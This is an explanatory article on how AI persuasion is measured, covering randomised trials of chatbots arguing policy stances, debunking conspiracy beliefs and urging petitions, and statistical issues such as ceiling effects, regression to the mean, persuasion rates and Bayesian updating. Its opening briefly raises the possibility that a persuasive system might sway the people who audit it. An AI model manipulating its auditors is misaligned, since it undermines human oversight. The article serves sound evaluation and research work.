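# Measuring AI persuasion risk when audience priors drive belief

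## How AI persuasion is measured, and where prior beliefs enter

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. In most research, the AI is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the persuasion takes place in a written conversation. Governments and AI companies test for this ability because political campaigns, swindlers and hostile states could use it to change minds cheaply, and because a persuasive system might also sway the people who audit it.

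Some tests of AI persuasion involve no human participants. A developer can check whether a model refuses to manipulate a user, or have it argue with a second model that plays the user. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's AI testing body), Gausen says these methods are among the most common and acknowledges that developers can run them often, but objects that they cover only the model's behaviour. How well an argument works depends on who reads it and what that person already thought. The institute's researchers therefore prefer randomised trials with human participants. Such trials have produced the best-known figures on AI persuasion.

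### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four such trials between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations held by 6,923 people. Study 1 went like this:

1. Each participant rated agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100. The score was the mean of three such ratings.
2. Software assigned the participant at random to a conversation partner. In the treatment groups the partner, an AI or a human, argued for the stance. In the control group ChatGPT-4o chatted about a neutral, non-political topic.
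3. The two exchanged text messages for up to ten turns. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person.
4. Participants rated the stance again, and the researchers compared the groups.

The persuasive effect is the average difference in final attitude between people exposed to the persuader and a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, used the same definition.

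Studies use a control group because people's answers can change even when no one tries to persuade them. Someone who types 50 because they have no opinion may well type 58 fifteen minutes later, and someone who starts at 3 has little room to move except up. Random assignment makes this drift about equal in both groups, so subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes it. The control group's activity determines what else the subtraction removes. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with a chatbot about travel, which removes the general effect of talking to a chatbot. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, they recorded a short statement of their own views, which also removes the change that comes from merely thinking about the issue. Neither kind of control fully removes demand effects, which occur when people change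 their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. A participant who has just heard the case for a policy can guess this more easily than one who has been discussing travel.

Asking people the question beforehand could bias the result, since they may feel bound by the number they already gave. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston's preprint *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* compared designs across six studies and found that asking beforehand made estimates much more precise, with little or no bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a re-examination with 13,163 US adults, found that asking first consistently shrank the measured effect, though only slightly on average. So if the before-and-after design is biased in this way, it probably understates persuasion a little.

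For the comparison itself, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression. In outline:

final rating = b × first rating + issue + condition + earlier conversations + persuader + participant + error

The "condition" term is the persuasive effect. The equation includes the first rating so that it compares people who began with similar attitudes. It includes persuader and participant terms because most participants took part in several conversations, as did the people trying to persuade them. It has no term that lets the effect of a condition vary with the first rating, so it estimates a single effect for all participants, whatever their prior attitude. The researchers tested for such variation separately and found that AI's lead over humans was larger among people who began less favourable to the stance.

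### The headline result, and what a point is

In Study 1, ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points relative to the control group. Roughly the top tenth of entrants in a three-week persuasion tournament moved people 7.2 points, and elite debaters moved them 8.3. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), moving people about 13 points in total.

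In Study 2, debaters came back after about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They reached 9.7 points but still trailed the AI by about 4. Professional canvassers in Study 3 reached 6.9 and trailed by about 6. The AI systems made far more checkable claims per conversation than the humans did, and in a fourth study AI also raised more money for charity. However, most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers asked again months later.

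Here, "13 points" means that average agreement ended 13 points further along a 100-point scale than it would have otherwise, not that 13 people in a hundred changed sides. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also reported an effect of about 13 percentage points, for a chatbot arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They counted anyone who expressed support on a five-point scale as a supporter and everyone else, including the indifferent, as a non-supporter, so their result means that about 13 more people in every hundred were supporters. Neither figure can be converted into the other without knowing where people stood at the start.

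### Belief, attitude, behaviour and risk

An attitude is an evaluation for or against something, such as agreement with a policy. A belief is holding a claim to be true, for instance that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Behaviour is what a person does, such as signing a petition, donating or voting. Research on AI persuasion often mixes the three. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered only seven studies, yet their outcomes included attitude change, policy support, intention to act, compliance and ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. Those ratings are the weakest measure. Chen and colleagues point out that perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks measured persuasiveness, and they criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying on such ratings.

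AI persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. These figures alone are weak evidence, because a moderate correlation could go undetected with so few conditions. An exploratory split by prior support points the same way, though. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

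Persuasion risk is the harm to expect from persuasion in the world. It depends on the size of the persuasive effect, how many people meet the persuader, how long the change lasts and what people do because of it. Chen and colleagues draw on political science to point out that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. An experiment that pays people to sit through the message measures only acceptance. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, treats mass impact as depending on both the effect per person and the number of people exposed, and argues that exposure varies far more in practice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, conclude from a field experiment that survey experiments likely overstate the risk, because openly persuasive conversations seldom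 arise unless somebody arranges them.

### Three audiences with the same average

Even for attitudes in a survey, the persuasive effect doesn't show whose attitudes changed. In an invented example, a hundred people rate a policy. Fifty oppose it and start at 30, and fifty favour it and start at 70, so the average is 50. After talking to a chatbot, the hundred average 60, while a similar control group stays at 50. The persuasive effect is 10 points, and each row of this table would produce that effect.

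| What happened | The 50 who began at 30 | The 50 who began at 70 | Average | People above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 10 | all at 40 | all at 80 | 60 | 50 |
| One person in five moves 50 | 20 at 80, 30 still at 30 | all still at 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Only those who already agreed move | all still at 30 | all at 90 | 60 | 50 |

If these people voted as they rated, the middle row would turn a tie into a 70–30 win, and the other two would change no votes. The bottom row shows a different harm, because the distance between the camps grows from 40 points to 60. Reporting the standard deviation would distinguish the bottom row, where it rises from 20 to 30, but it would not separate the other two rows from each other, because it stays at 20 in both.

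Splitting the result by starting side is more informative. In the top row, opponents and supporters both gain 10. In the middle row, opponents gain 20 and supporters gain nothing, while in the bottom row supporters gain 20 and opponents gain nothing. An average gain of 20 among opponents could still mean either that two in five rose by 50 or that all of them rose by 20. An evaluator therefore also needs the spread of individual changes, compared with the spread in the control group, because some people's answers change even without a persuader.

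### Priors, party and attention

A person's prior is what they believe about a claim before the message arrives. It has a position, for or against, and a strength, which is how much evidence it would take to change it. A rating from 0 to 100 records only the position. Two people can both answer 50, one because they have never considered the question and the other because they have read both sides for years and found them evenly matched. The message would probably move the first person more.

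*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) uses a fuller set of measures. Before the treatment, its 1,500 participants separately rated their attitude, their confidence and the importance of the issue from 0 to 100. Attitudes averaged about 50, confidence a little over 60 and importance in the low 40s. The standard deviation of the attitude scores was about 25, so the average describes rather few of the participants. The corresponding concept for a whole audience is prior agreement, the extent to which the audience already holds the view the persuader argues for.

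Partisan identity is a person's attachment to a political party as a group they belong to. It differs from a prior about any one policy, but in practice the two occur together, which makes results hard to interpret. Democrats and Republicans often start with different priors. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), an economics experiment on trust in news, notes that they can then reach different conclusions in a way that is consistent with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. A gap between the parties after a conversation therefore doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly.

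Inattention means failing to process a message or survey question, or to consider whether a claim is accurate, regardless of one's views. Researchers try to screen it out of experiments. In the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues excluded participants who failed an engagement check scored by GPT-4. The 13-point figure therefore describes people who volunteered for a paid conversation and were at least minimally engaged.

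### Three explanations of who moves

Researchers have three rival accounts of why some people move and others do not.

- **Rational updating:** people weigh a message against what they already have reason to believe, and they move by different amounts because they start from different priors.
- **Partisan bias:** people judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome to their party, a habit that psychologists call motivated reasoning.
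- **Lack of thought:** people accept or ignore claims because they do not stop to examine them, whichever party the claims favour.

The disagreement between the last two is an old one in research on false news. The psychologists Pennycook and Rand found that people who think more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suit their own party. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of this research, lists studies that agree with them and one that found the opposite. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* cites two reanalyses whose authors think Pennycook and Rand underestimated partisanship.

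Evaluators cannot tell which of these accounts is right from an average persuasive effect, and splitting the results by party helps only a little. In the bottom row of the table, supporters became firmer in their views and opponents did not change theirs. The opponents may have held stronger priors and been right to want more evidence than a 15-minute chat could supply. They may instead have dismissed the argument because it came from the other side, or only skimmed it. The ratings would look the same in each case, so evaluators need to measure the strength of people's priors, their attachment to a party and their attention separately.

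## Prior agreement: who has room to move, and which side is argued

Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most five points, however good the argument. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and its counterpart at the bottom of the scale a floor effect. These effects can give the same persuader different scores with audiences that differ in prior agreement. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might raise everyone's rating by 20 points, or to 100 if they start above 80. An audience that starts at 60 would gain 20 points, and one that starts at 90 would gain 10. Someone who saw only these average gains, and thought they came from two different chatbots, would conclude that one was twice as persuasive as the other.

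Subtracting a control group's change doesn't correct for a ceiling effect, because the scale had no room to record the missing movement. Ceilings also reduce the measured effects of strong persuaders more than those of weak ones. If one chatbot adds 20 points in an audience with room to move but only 10 in an audience near the top of the scale, its lead over a rival that adds 8 points in both shrinks from 12 points to 2.

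Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar narrowing in their trials of AI against expert humans. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for participants at the 25th percentile of prior support for the stance and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect "less room for change" among people who already agreed.

Room on the scale could explain all of the narrowing or only part of it, depending on where the two percentiles fell. If, for illustration, they fell at ratings of 30 and 70, a person at 70 would still have 30 points left, about twice as far as the AI moved people on average, so the limit of 100 would not affect a typical participant. But people may be reluctant to use the end of a scale. If each persuader closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, the AI's lead will shrink in proportion to the room, which falls from 70 points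 to 30, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The reported lead shrank by almost exactly that ratio. With starting points of 40 and 60, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1. The result is therefore compatible with an AI that is especially good at persuading sceptics, and also with one that has the same proportional advantage with everyone.

Ceiling effects are less of a problem for the conversion figures. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. All of these participants had at least half the scale left to move up, so ceilings can hardly explain the gap. This is good evidence that AI converts more opponents than humans do, but it doesn't establish that AI's advantage is greater with opponents than with supporters. The conversion rate also counts a move from 48 to 52 the same as a move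 from 5 to 90.

Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 participant characteristics, and only one other, knowledge of the issue, clearly changed AI's lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge has more to do with the strength of a prior than with its position, so this difference is harder to explain by how much room people had to move.

### Regression to the mean

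A rating combines a fairly stable view with noise, such as a passing mood or a careless click. People picked out for a very high first rating include many whose noise happened to push them up. When they answer again, the noise is different, and on average they come down. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In its simplest form:

expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

Here m is the average in the population and r is the reliability of the question, the share of the variation between people that is stable. With m = 50 and r = 0.8, people who first answered 90 will average 82 the next time. An AI that argued for a lower answer between the two measurements would appear to have lowered their answers by eight points, even if it had no effect.

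Studies of people who believe something false are especially prone to regression to the mean, because they select participants for high ratings. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue against conspiracy theories and analysed only people who rated their chosen theory at 50 or above. The average starting rating was about 81. Their first experiment compared versions of the debunking conversation, and their second added a control group that chatted with the AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard debunking conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean and other drift made up about a tenth of the raw change.

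Drift would account for a larger fraction of the change with a weaker persuader. In the first experiment, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning. If drift was the same there, it produced more than a third of that fall. An evaluator therefore can't compare the raw change among selected believers in one study with the raw change in a general sample in another, where upward and downward noise roughly cancel. Each study needs a control group selected by the same rule as its treatment group.

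Regression to the mean also misleads within a single study. If a researcher plots each person's change against their first rating, noise alone will make the high scorers fall and the low scorers rise. The test is therefore whether the slope differs between the treated and control groups. Costello and colleagues checked this after the fact and found no clear difference. The treatment effect was 0.9 points smaller for each standard deviation of prior belief, with a confidence interval from 3.8 smaller to 2.0 larger. Everyone could fall by at least 50 points, so lack of room cannot have hidden much. Holding a more extreme belief apparently did little to reduce the treatment effect.

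People with stronger priors may be more resistant to persuasion, based on measures that capture the strength of a prior more directly. People who called the theory very important to their worldview moved 9.8 points relative to the control group, while the others moved 14.7, though the difference could be due to chance. People who had found earlier counterarguments weak or unconvincing also moved less.

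### Did the firmest election deniers move most?

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. An AI checked the claim each person had written down and argued against it. According to the abstract, denialism decreased most among participants who started with the strongest denialism, the people one would expect to be hardest to persuade.

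Room to move could produce a difference in the direction of the abstract's claim, though a small one. Someone who puts the likelihood that fraud decided the election at 100 can come down by 100 points, and someone at 60 by only 60. In the first experiment, the conversation tailored to a person's evidence lowered the rating by 3.7 points more than an AI that merely declared the claim false. In the second, it lowered the rating by 3.6 points more than a chat about cats and dogs. Almost everyone in such a sample could drop by four points. But if ratings fall by a fixed proportion, a persuader who takes 4 points off a rating of 100 would take only 2.4 off a rating of 60.

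Regression to the mean is the more serious worry. In their supplement, Hopkins and colleagues note that low initial scores tended to rise and high ones to fall, which is the pattern noise alone would produce. Noise is also one-sided at the top of the scale, because when someone who starts at 100 gives a careless second answer, any change counts as movement towards the AI.

The comparisons between groups don't support the abstract. Hopkins and colleagues fitted flexible curves and concluded that the effect of the conversations did not depend on where people began. A simpler linear model of the first experiment pointed in the opposite direction from the abstract. Each extra point of initial denialism reduced the fall by 0.14 points, so a person who began 20 points higher moved 2.8 points less. In the second experiment, the estimate was much smaller and indistinguishable from zero. Splitting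 the first sample into "die-hards" and the rest gave falls of 4.2 and 3.3 points, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.6, which is far too imprecise to rank the groups. The abstract's sentence probably describes raw decreases. The tables support the more modest claim that the AI moved firm deniers about as much as mild ones.

That would still be worth knowing, and it agrees with an older finding about human persuasion. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), a book manuscript on political persuasion, argues that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount. The narrowing lead in the expert-human trials doesn't refute this, because it concerns a difference between persuaders, and a ceiling would shrink that difference near the top of the scale even if the effects were otherwise parallel.

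### Which side the AI argues

An experimenter's choice of which side to argue can change how much room participants have to move. The simplest design has the AI argue the same side to everybody. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with ten policy stances, which the debaters had chosen by vote as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did the same in the first of two experiments, where the chatbots always argued for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants or against a higher minimum wage. The design is realistic because a real campaign also has one goal, but the score then partly reflects the audience's existing lean. If a model does better on tuition than on wages, the difference may come from the arguments available or from more of the sample having started out opposed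 to the side it argued.

Choosing at random which side the AI argues partly addresses differences in how far audiences can move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) varied which candidate or position the AI promoted. On a 0–100 agreement scale, a person who starts at p can move up to 100 − p points if the AI argues for the position and up to p points if it argues against. If both sides are equally likely, the average is 50 points whatever p is, so every audience has the same expected room to move.

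Equal room does not guarantee an equal effect, though. The invented chatbot from the start of this section would move a person at 50 by 20 points in either direction. It would move a person at 95 by 5 points up or 20 down, an average of 12.5. An audience with many people at the extremes would still produce a lower score. Researchers should report the effect in each direction as well as the average, because the evidence may be better on one side.

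In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had the AI argue against whatever view the participant had just given. This gives everyone room to move toward the AI's position, and nobody hears a case they already accept. However, the first question had no neutral answer, so undecided people had to choose a side, while the scale used afterwards had a neutral point. Some people could therefore move off the side they chose without being persuaded. Comparing them with a control group corrects for this only if the researchers sort control participants by the same first answer. The design also can't detect whether an AI hardens the views of people who already agree with it, because nobody talks to an AI that argues for their view.

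Researchers can also keep the design unchanged and adjust for the prior statistically. Including the first rating in the regression, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, makes the comparison within one trial more precise, but it doesn't make two trials comparable. Suppose model A moves opponents 15 points and supporters 5, while model B moves them 13 and 4. If A is tested on an audience that is 20% opponents and B on one that is 80% opponents, A averages 7 points and B averages 11.2, even though A is more persuasive with both groups.

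Researchers can correct for this by estimating each model's effect at every level of the prior and then averaging those effects over one common audience. With equal numbers of opponents and supporters, A scores 10 and B scores 8.5. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction when they took the effect of a human campaign advertisement from an earlier experiment. They reweighted the earlier sample to resemble the new one on ten background measures, and the advertisement's effect dropped from 9.7 percentage points to 5.9. The two samples had differed only slightly on each measure, so even a modest mismatch between audiences can change the estimate substantially. Reweighting can't show how a model would do with opponents if the trial included none.

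### Counting flips and strengthenings

The choice of scoring rule matters as much as the choice of side. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, people answered on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the AI argued for or against a position. The study used two yes-or-no outcomes instead of the average shift.

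- **Belief flip:** the participant began on the side opposed to the AI's goal and ended on the AI's side of 50.
- **Belief strengthening:** the participant began on the AI's side, or at exactly 50, and ended further in that direction.

Each person is eligible for only one of the two, depending on where they started. This table applies the definitions to some awkward cases in which the AI argues against a policy, so a lower number means success.

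| Start and end | Points towards the AI's side | Flip | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 2 | yes | not eligible |
| 95 to 55 | 40 | no | not eligible |
| 50 to 49 | 1 | not eligible | yes |
| 40 to 10 | 30 | not eligible | yes |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | not eligible | no |

The rule doesn't count the person who went from 95 to 55 as a success, even though they abandoned near-certainty, but it does count the person who went from 51 to 49, who may have only nudged a slider. The rule makes some sense for a vote or a purchase, since people act on which side they are on, and a doubtful supporter still votes in favour. But it is a crude measure of belief, and its results depend heavily on how many participants began near the middle. The last row shows the ceiling problem again, this time at the bottom of the scale, where someone already at the extreme has no way to succeed and counts as a failure.

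Even so, the split separates persuading opponents from strengthening supporters' beliefs, and the two effects can differ. In the health conversations, for instance, one version of the AI strengthened beliefs less often than printed information did.

Akbulut and colleagues report each outcome as an odds ratio against a group that read flip cards, and the cards were one-sided too. The odds of an event are the share of people to whom it happens divided by the share to whom it doesn't. If 20% flip after reading cards and 30% after talking to the AI, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, a ratio of 1.7. If 1% and 1.7% flip, the ratio is also about 1.7, so the ratio doesn't show how many people flipped. And because it compares the AI with one-sided cards, it doesn't measure how far the AI moves people compared with leaving them alone.

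Costello and colleagues also counted crossings of the midpoint, but they compared the debunking conversation with an unrelated one and reported the raw shares. Of those who began above 50, 23.1% ended below it after the debunking conversation, against 1.5% in the control group. The control figure shows how rarely believers this confident cross the midpoint without a debunking conversation. It would be much higher in a sample where many people started close to 50.

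### The persuasion rate

Economists had met the same problem in studies of advertising and elections. A message that raises support from 80% to 84% looks feebler than one that raises it from 50% to 60%, yet it had far fewer people left to convince. DellaVigna and Kaplan dealt with this in 2007, in a study of the effect of the Fox News channel on voting, by introducing the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the field, use it to compare results from very different settings. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive the message and are not already persuaded:

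f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

In this formula, yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares that receive the message. y0 is the share who would have done it without any message, and researchers usually substitute yC for it. When everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group receives the message, eT − eC equals 1 and drops out. A rise from 50% to 60% then gives 10/50, and a rise from 80% to 84% gives 4/20. Both are a persuasion rate of 20%.

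Exposure can matter even more than the starting point. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point where 80% would have voted anyway. If only a tenth of the households received it, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

Changing the score can also reverse a ranking. In an experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12. Purchases rose by 5% among frequent buyers and by 14% among infrequent ones. But the persuasion rate, which counts people who bought something and otherwise wouldn't have, was 7.0% for frequent buyers and 4.3% for infrequent ones.

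For the conspiracy conversations, the same formula gives (23.1 − 1.5)/(100 − 1.5), or about 22%. This is close to the plain difference of 21.6 points because almost nobody in the control group had crossed over. The correction matters only when much of the audience already agrees.

Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, define the persuasion rate in causal terms, as the probability that someone supports the position with the message, given that they would not have supported it without the message. They call the ordinary difference in support too conservative a measure of persuasion because it divides the number of people persuaded by the whole audience, including those for whom the message was "preaching to the converted".

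The calculation requires "no backlash," Jun and Lee's term for the condition that nobody who would have supported the position turns against it because of the message. If 50 people in a hundred would support a policy anyway, and a chatbot wins over 15 of the rest but repels 5 of the supporters, support ends at 60 and the formula gives 20%. The true share of non-supporters won over is 15 out of 50, or 30%. With backlash, the formula gives only a lower bound on that share, and it doesn't show how many supporters were lost.

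Outside a laboratory, the error can go the other way. Jun and Lee showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) that the commonly used measure often overstates the true rate, partly because its formula mixes two populations. Dividing by exposure gives the effect on people who choose to watch a channel or open a letter, and they are seldom typical. The final term, however, describes how many people in the whole population remain to be persuaded. A trial that exposes every treated participant to the persuader avoids this mismatch.

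Researchers also have to choose who counts as "not already persuaded". In *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later work on Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate for Democratic voters who switched to the Republicans and a separate mobilisation rate for non-voters who turned out. An AI evaluation that pools opponents with undecided people may combine two groups that respond very differently.

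The persuasion rate is also a poor measure of consequences. A message that takes support from 50% to 60% gains ten people in every hundred, while one that takes it from 80% to 84% gains four, and that difference could decide an election. Jun and Lee propose also reporting the reverse rate, which is the share of eventual supporters who would not have been supporters without the message. It is 10/60, or 17%, in the first case and 4/84, or 5%, in the second. Both rates need a yes-or-no outcome, so on an attitude scale they have the same weakness as the flip rule, and neither counts a supporter who becomes more extreme. Scoring in log-odds, which stretches out the ends of the scale, is one way to keep the size of each move.

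Finally, equal rates need not mean equally persuasive messages. The formula assumes that the remaining non-supporters in each audience are equally open to argument. When half the public still disagrees, many of them may never have thought much about the question, but once the people who are easiest to persuade have changed their minds and only a fifth still disagrees, those left may have firm reasons. Persuading one in five of that smaller group would then be harder.

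## Bayesian updating: how far a message should move different people

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much harder it is to move somebody who is already fairly sure. Write H for a claim and D for a message or any other piece of evidence. A person's belief in H after meeting D should be:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(D | H) is the probability of meeting D if H is true, and P(H) is the prior. The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the belief that the claim is false. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(D), which is usually the hardest part to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

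P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

This table shows what a message with a likelihood ratio of 2 should do to people with different priors.

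| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In the table, everyone receives equally strong evidence and weighs it correctly. The average belief moves 16.7 points when everyone starts at 50%, but only 6.5 points when the audience is split evenly between 10% and 90%, even though the message and the mean prior are the same.

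Under Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 2, the person who moves furthest starts at about 41%, and people on either side move less. A person at 10% moves only about half as far as a person at 50%, despite having 90 points of scale left, so lack of room can't explain the difference. If a persuader closed a fixed share of the remaining gap, people at the bottom of the scale would move furthest. Splitting the results into opponents and supporters therefore isn't enough, because it pools opponents at 45%, who should move a lot, with opponents at 2%, who should hardly move.

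Bayes' rule can also be used to work out the likelihood ratio implied by a change in belief. Going from 50% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and going from 85% to 95% takes one of about 3.4, so a ten-point change is a bigger response to evidence in the second case.

### Strong and weak priors

In the odds form, a prior is a single number, so two people at 50% respond identically to the same likelihood ratio, no matter how firmly they hold their beliefs. But the ratio itself partly reflects that firmness. Someone who has read a lot about the question has probably met the argument before and already counted it, so hearing it again gives them almost no new evidence, and their ratio is close to 1.

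Strength has a more direct role when the belief concerns a quantity, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would cost. Coppock describes the version that political scientists have argued over most, the "normal-normal" model. It treats the prior as a best guess surrounded by a bell curve of uncertainty, and the evidence as an estimate with a bell curve of its own. The new guess is a weighted average:

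new guess = (s × old guess + e × message's estimate) / (s + e)

The weights s and e are the precisions of the prior and of the message. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a person who is very sure has a high s. Suppose a message points to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a precision of 1. A person at 50 with a prior precision of 1 moves to 65. If their prior precision were 9, they would move to 53, a fifth as far.

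The weighted average and the odds form also predict different shifts for people who start with different beliefs. Under the weighted average, with a prior precision of 1, someone at 20 moves 30 points towards the message, someone at 80 doesn't move, and someone at 90 drops to 85. The most distant opponents move most, and the two sides draw together. In the odds form, evidence for a claim never lowers anyone's belief in it, and distant opponents move little.

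The claim that people update like Bayesians therefore leads to different predictions depending on what else is assumed. Coppock recounts a dispute about one such assumption. The political scientist Larry Bartels took the failure of Democrats and Republicans to converge as a sign of partisan bias, since people with different priors should eventually agree if they keep seeing the same evidence. John Bullock replied that they need converge only if the thing they are judging stays the same, and a party's merits may change from year to year. For AI persuasion, the odds form seems to fit better when a chatbot argues that a claim is true, and the weighted average when it argues for a particular number.

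Neither formula describes well how people respond to even the simplest evidence. In experiments from the 1960s that Coppock describes, participants saw coloured balls drawn from an urn and had to judge whether it held mostly red or mostly blue ones. They consistently updated their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required.

### Scoring in log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

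log(new odds) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(old odds)

On the log-odds scale, everybody in the table above moves by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the audience at 50% and the split audience get the same score. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) plots changes in belief on this scale and cites several studies in which people's sense of uncertainty often corresponded to log-odds.

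An answer of 0 or 100 has infinite log-odds, so no finite likelihood ratio can shift it. Karabelnicoff and Madsen dropped eight participants with priors of 0 or 1 for this reason in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, an experiment on workplace emails. Research on conspiracy theories could hardly do the same. In Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, the researcher David Rand says that the most common starting rating in his team's first study of AI and conspiracy theories was 100 out of 100. One participant, who thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, went from 100 to 40 after talking to the model. A Bayesian who was 100% certain could not have changed their rating, so 100 on a slider must mean something more like "very sure".

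Researchers can include people who answer 100 by treating that answer as 99, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. A fall from 100 to 95 counts as a log-odds change of 1.65 if the cap is 99 and 3.96 if it is 99.9. Noise is a problem even without a cap, because a slip of the mouse from 98 to 96 scores slightly more than a considered move from 50 to 66.

When someone rates a wealth tax at 70, the rating mixes beliefs about what the tax would do with views about what is fair, so it isn't a 70% probability of anything. Either part can change without the other. In a 1997 experiment that Jern and colleagues discuss, people read two conflicting studies about stereotypes of homosexuals, and their general attitudes diverged although their beliefs about the facts did not. Log-odds suit a question about probability, such as "how likely is it that fraud decided the election?" For agreement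 with a policy, they only stretch the scale, and it is probably more honest to report the change in points at several starting levels.

### Doubting the source

In practice, the likelihood ratio, treated so far as a fixed property of the message, depends on who is speaking, and a listener may be unsure how reliable the speaker is. Rand gives the example of a man in a tinfoil hat who stops him in the street and claims to have been abducted by aliens. Rand doesn't become more inclined to believe in aliens, because the man is far more likely to be a crank. Rand argues that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring claims that fit what one already believes, is often reasonable because a listener has to judge the claim and its source together.

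Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is as likely to be reliable as not. A reliable speaker asserts a given claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An unreliable speaker asserts it half the time either way. For this listener, the probability of hearing the assertion is 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3.

- A listener who began at 90% on the claim goes to 95%, and now gives the speaker a 62% chance of being reliable.
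- A listener who began at 10% goes to 21%, and now gives the speaker a 26% chance of being reliable.

Both listeners moved towards the claim, but the first now trusts the speaker much more than the second does. If the same speaker then makes an unrelated claim that both listeners consider 50% likely, the first listener's belief rises to 75% and the second's to 61%. In a ten-turn conversation, an early claim that the listener finds absurd could make all the speaker's later claims less persuasive.

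A message can barely change someone's belief if they distrust its source. Coppock imagines a climate sceptic who gives global warming a 1% chance of being real and thinks scientists can write more or less whatever they like. The sceptic expects a report announcing warming with 99% probability if warming is real and 98% if it isn't, so reading the report raises the sceptic's belief only from 1% to 1.01%. The sceptic has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the update is small because of the assumption about scientists. Bayes' rule alone isn't enough to judge whether that assumption is sensible.

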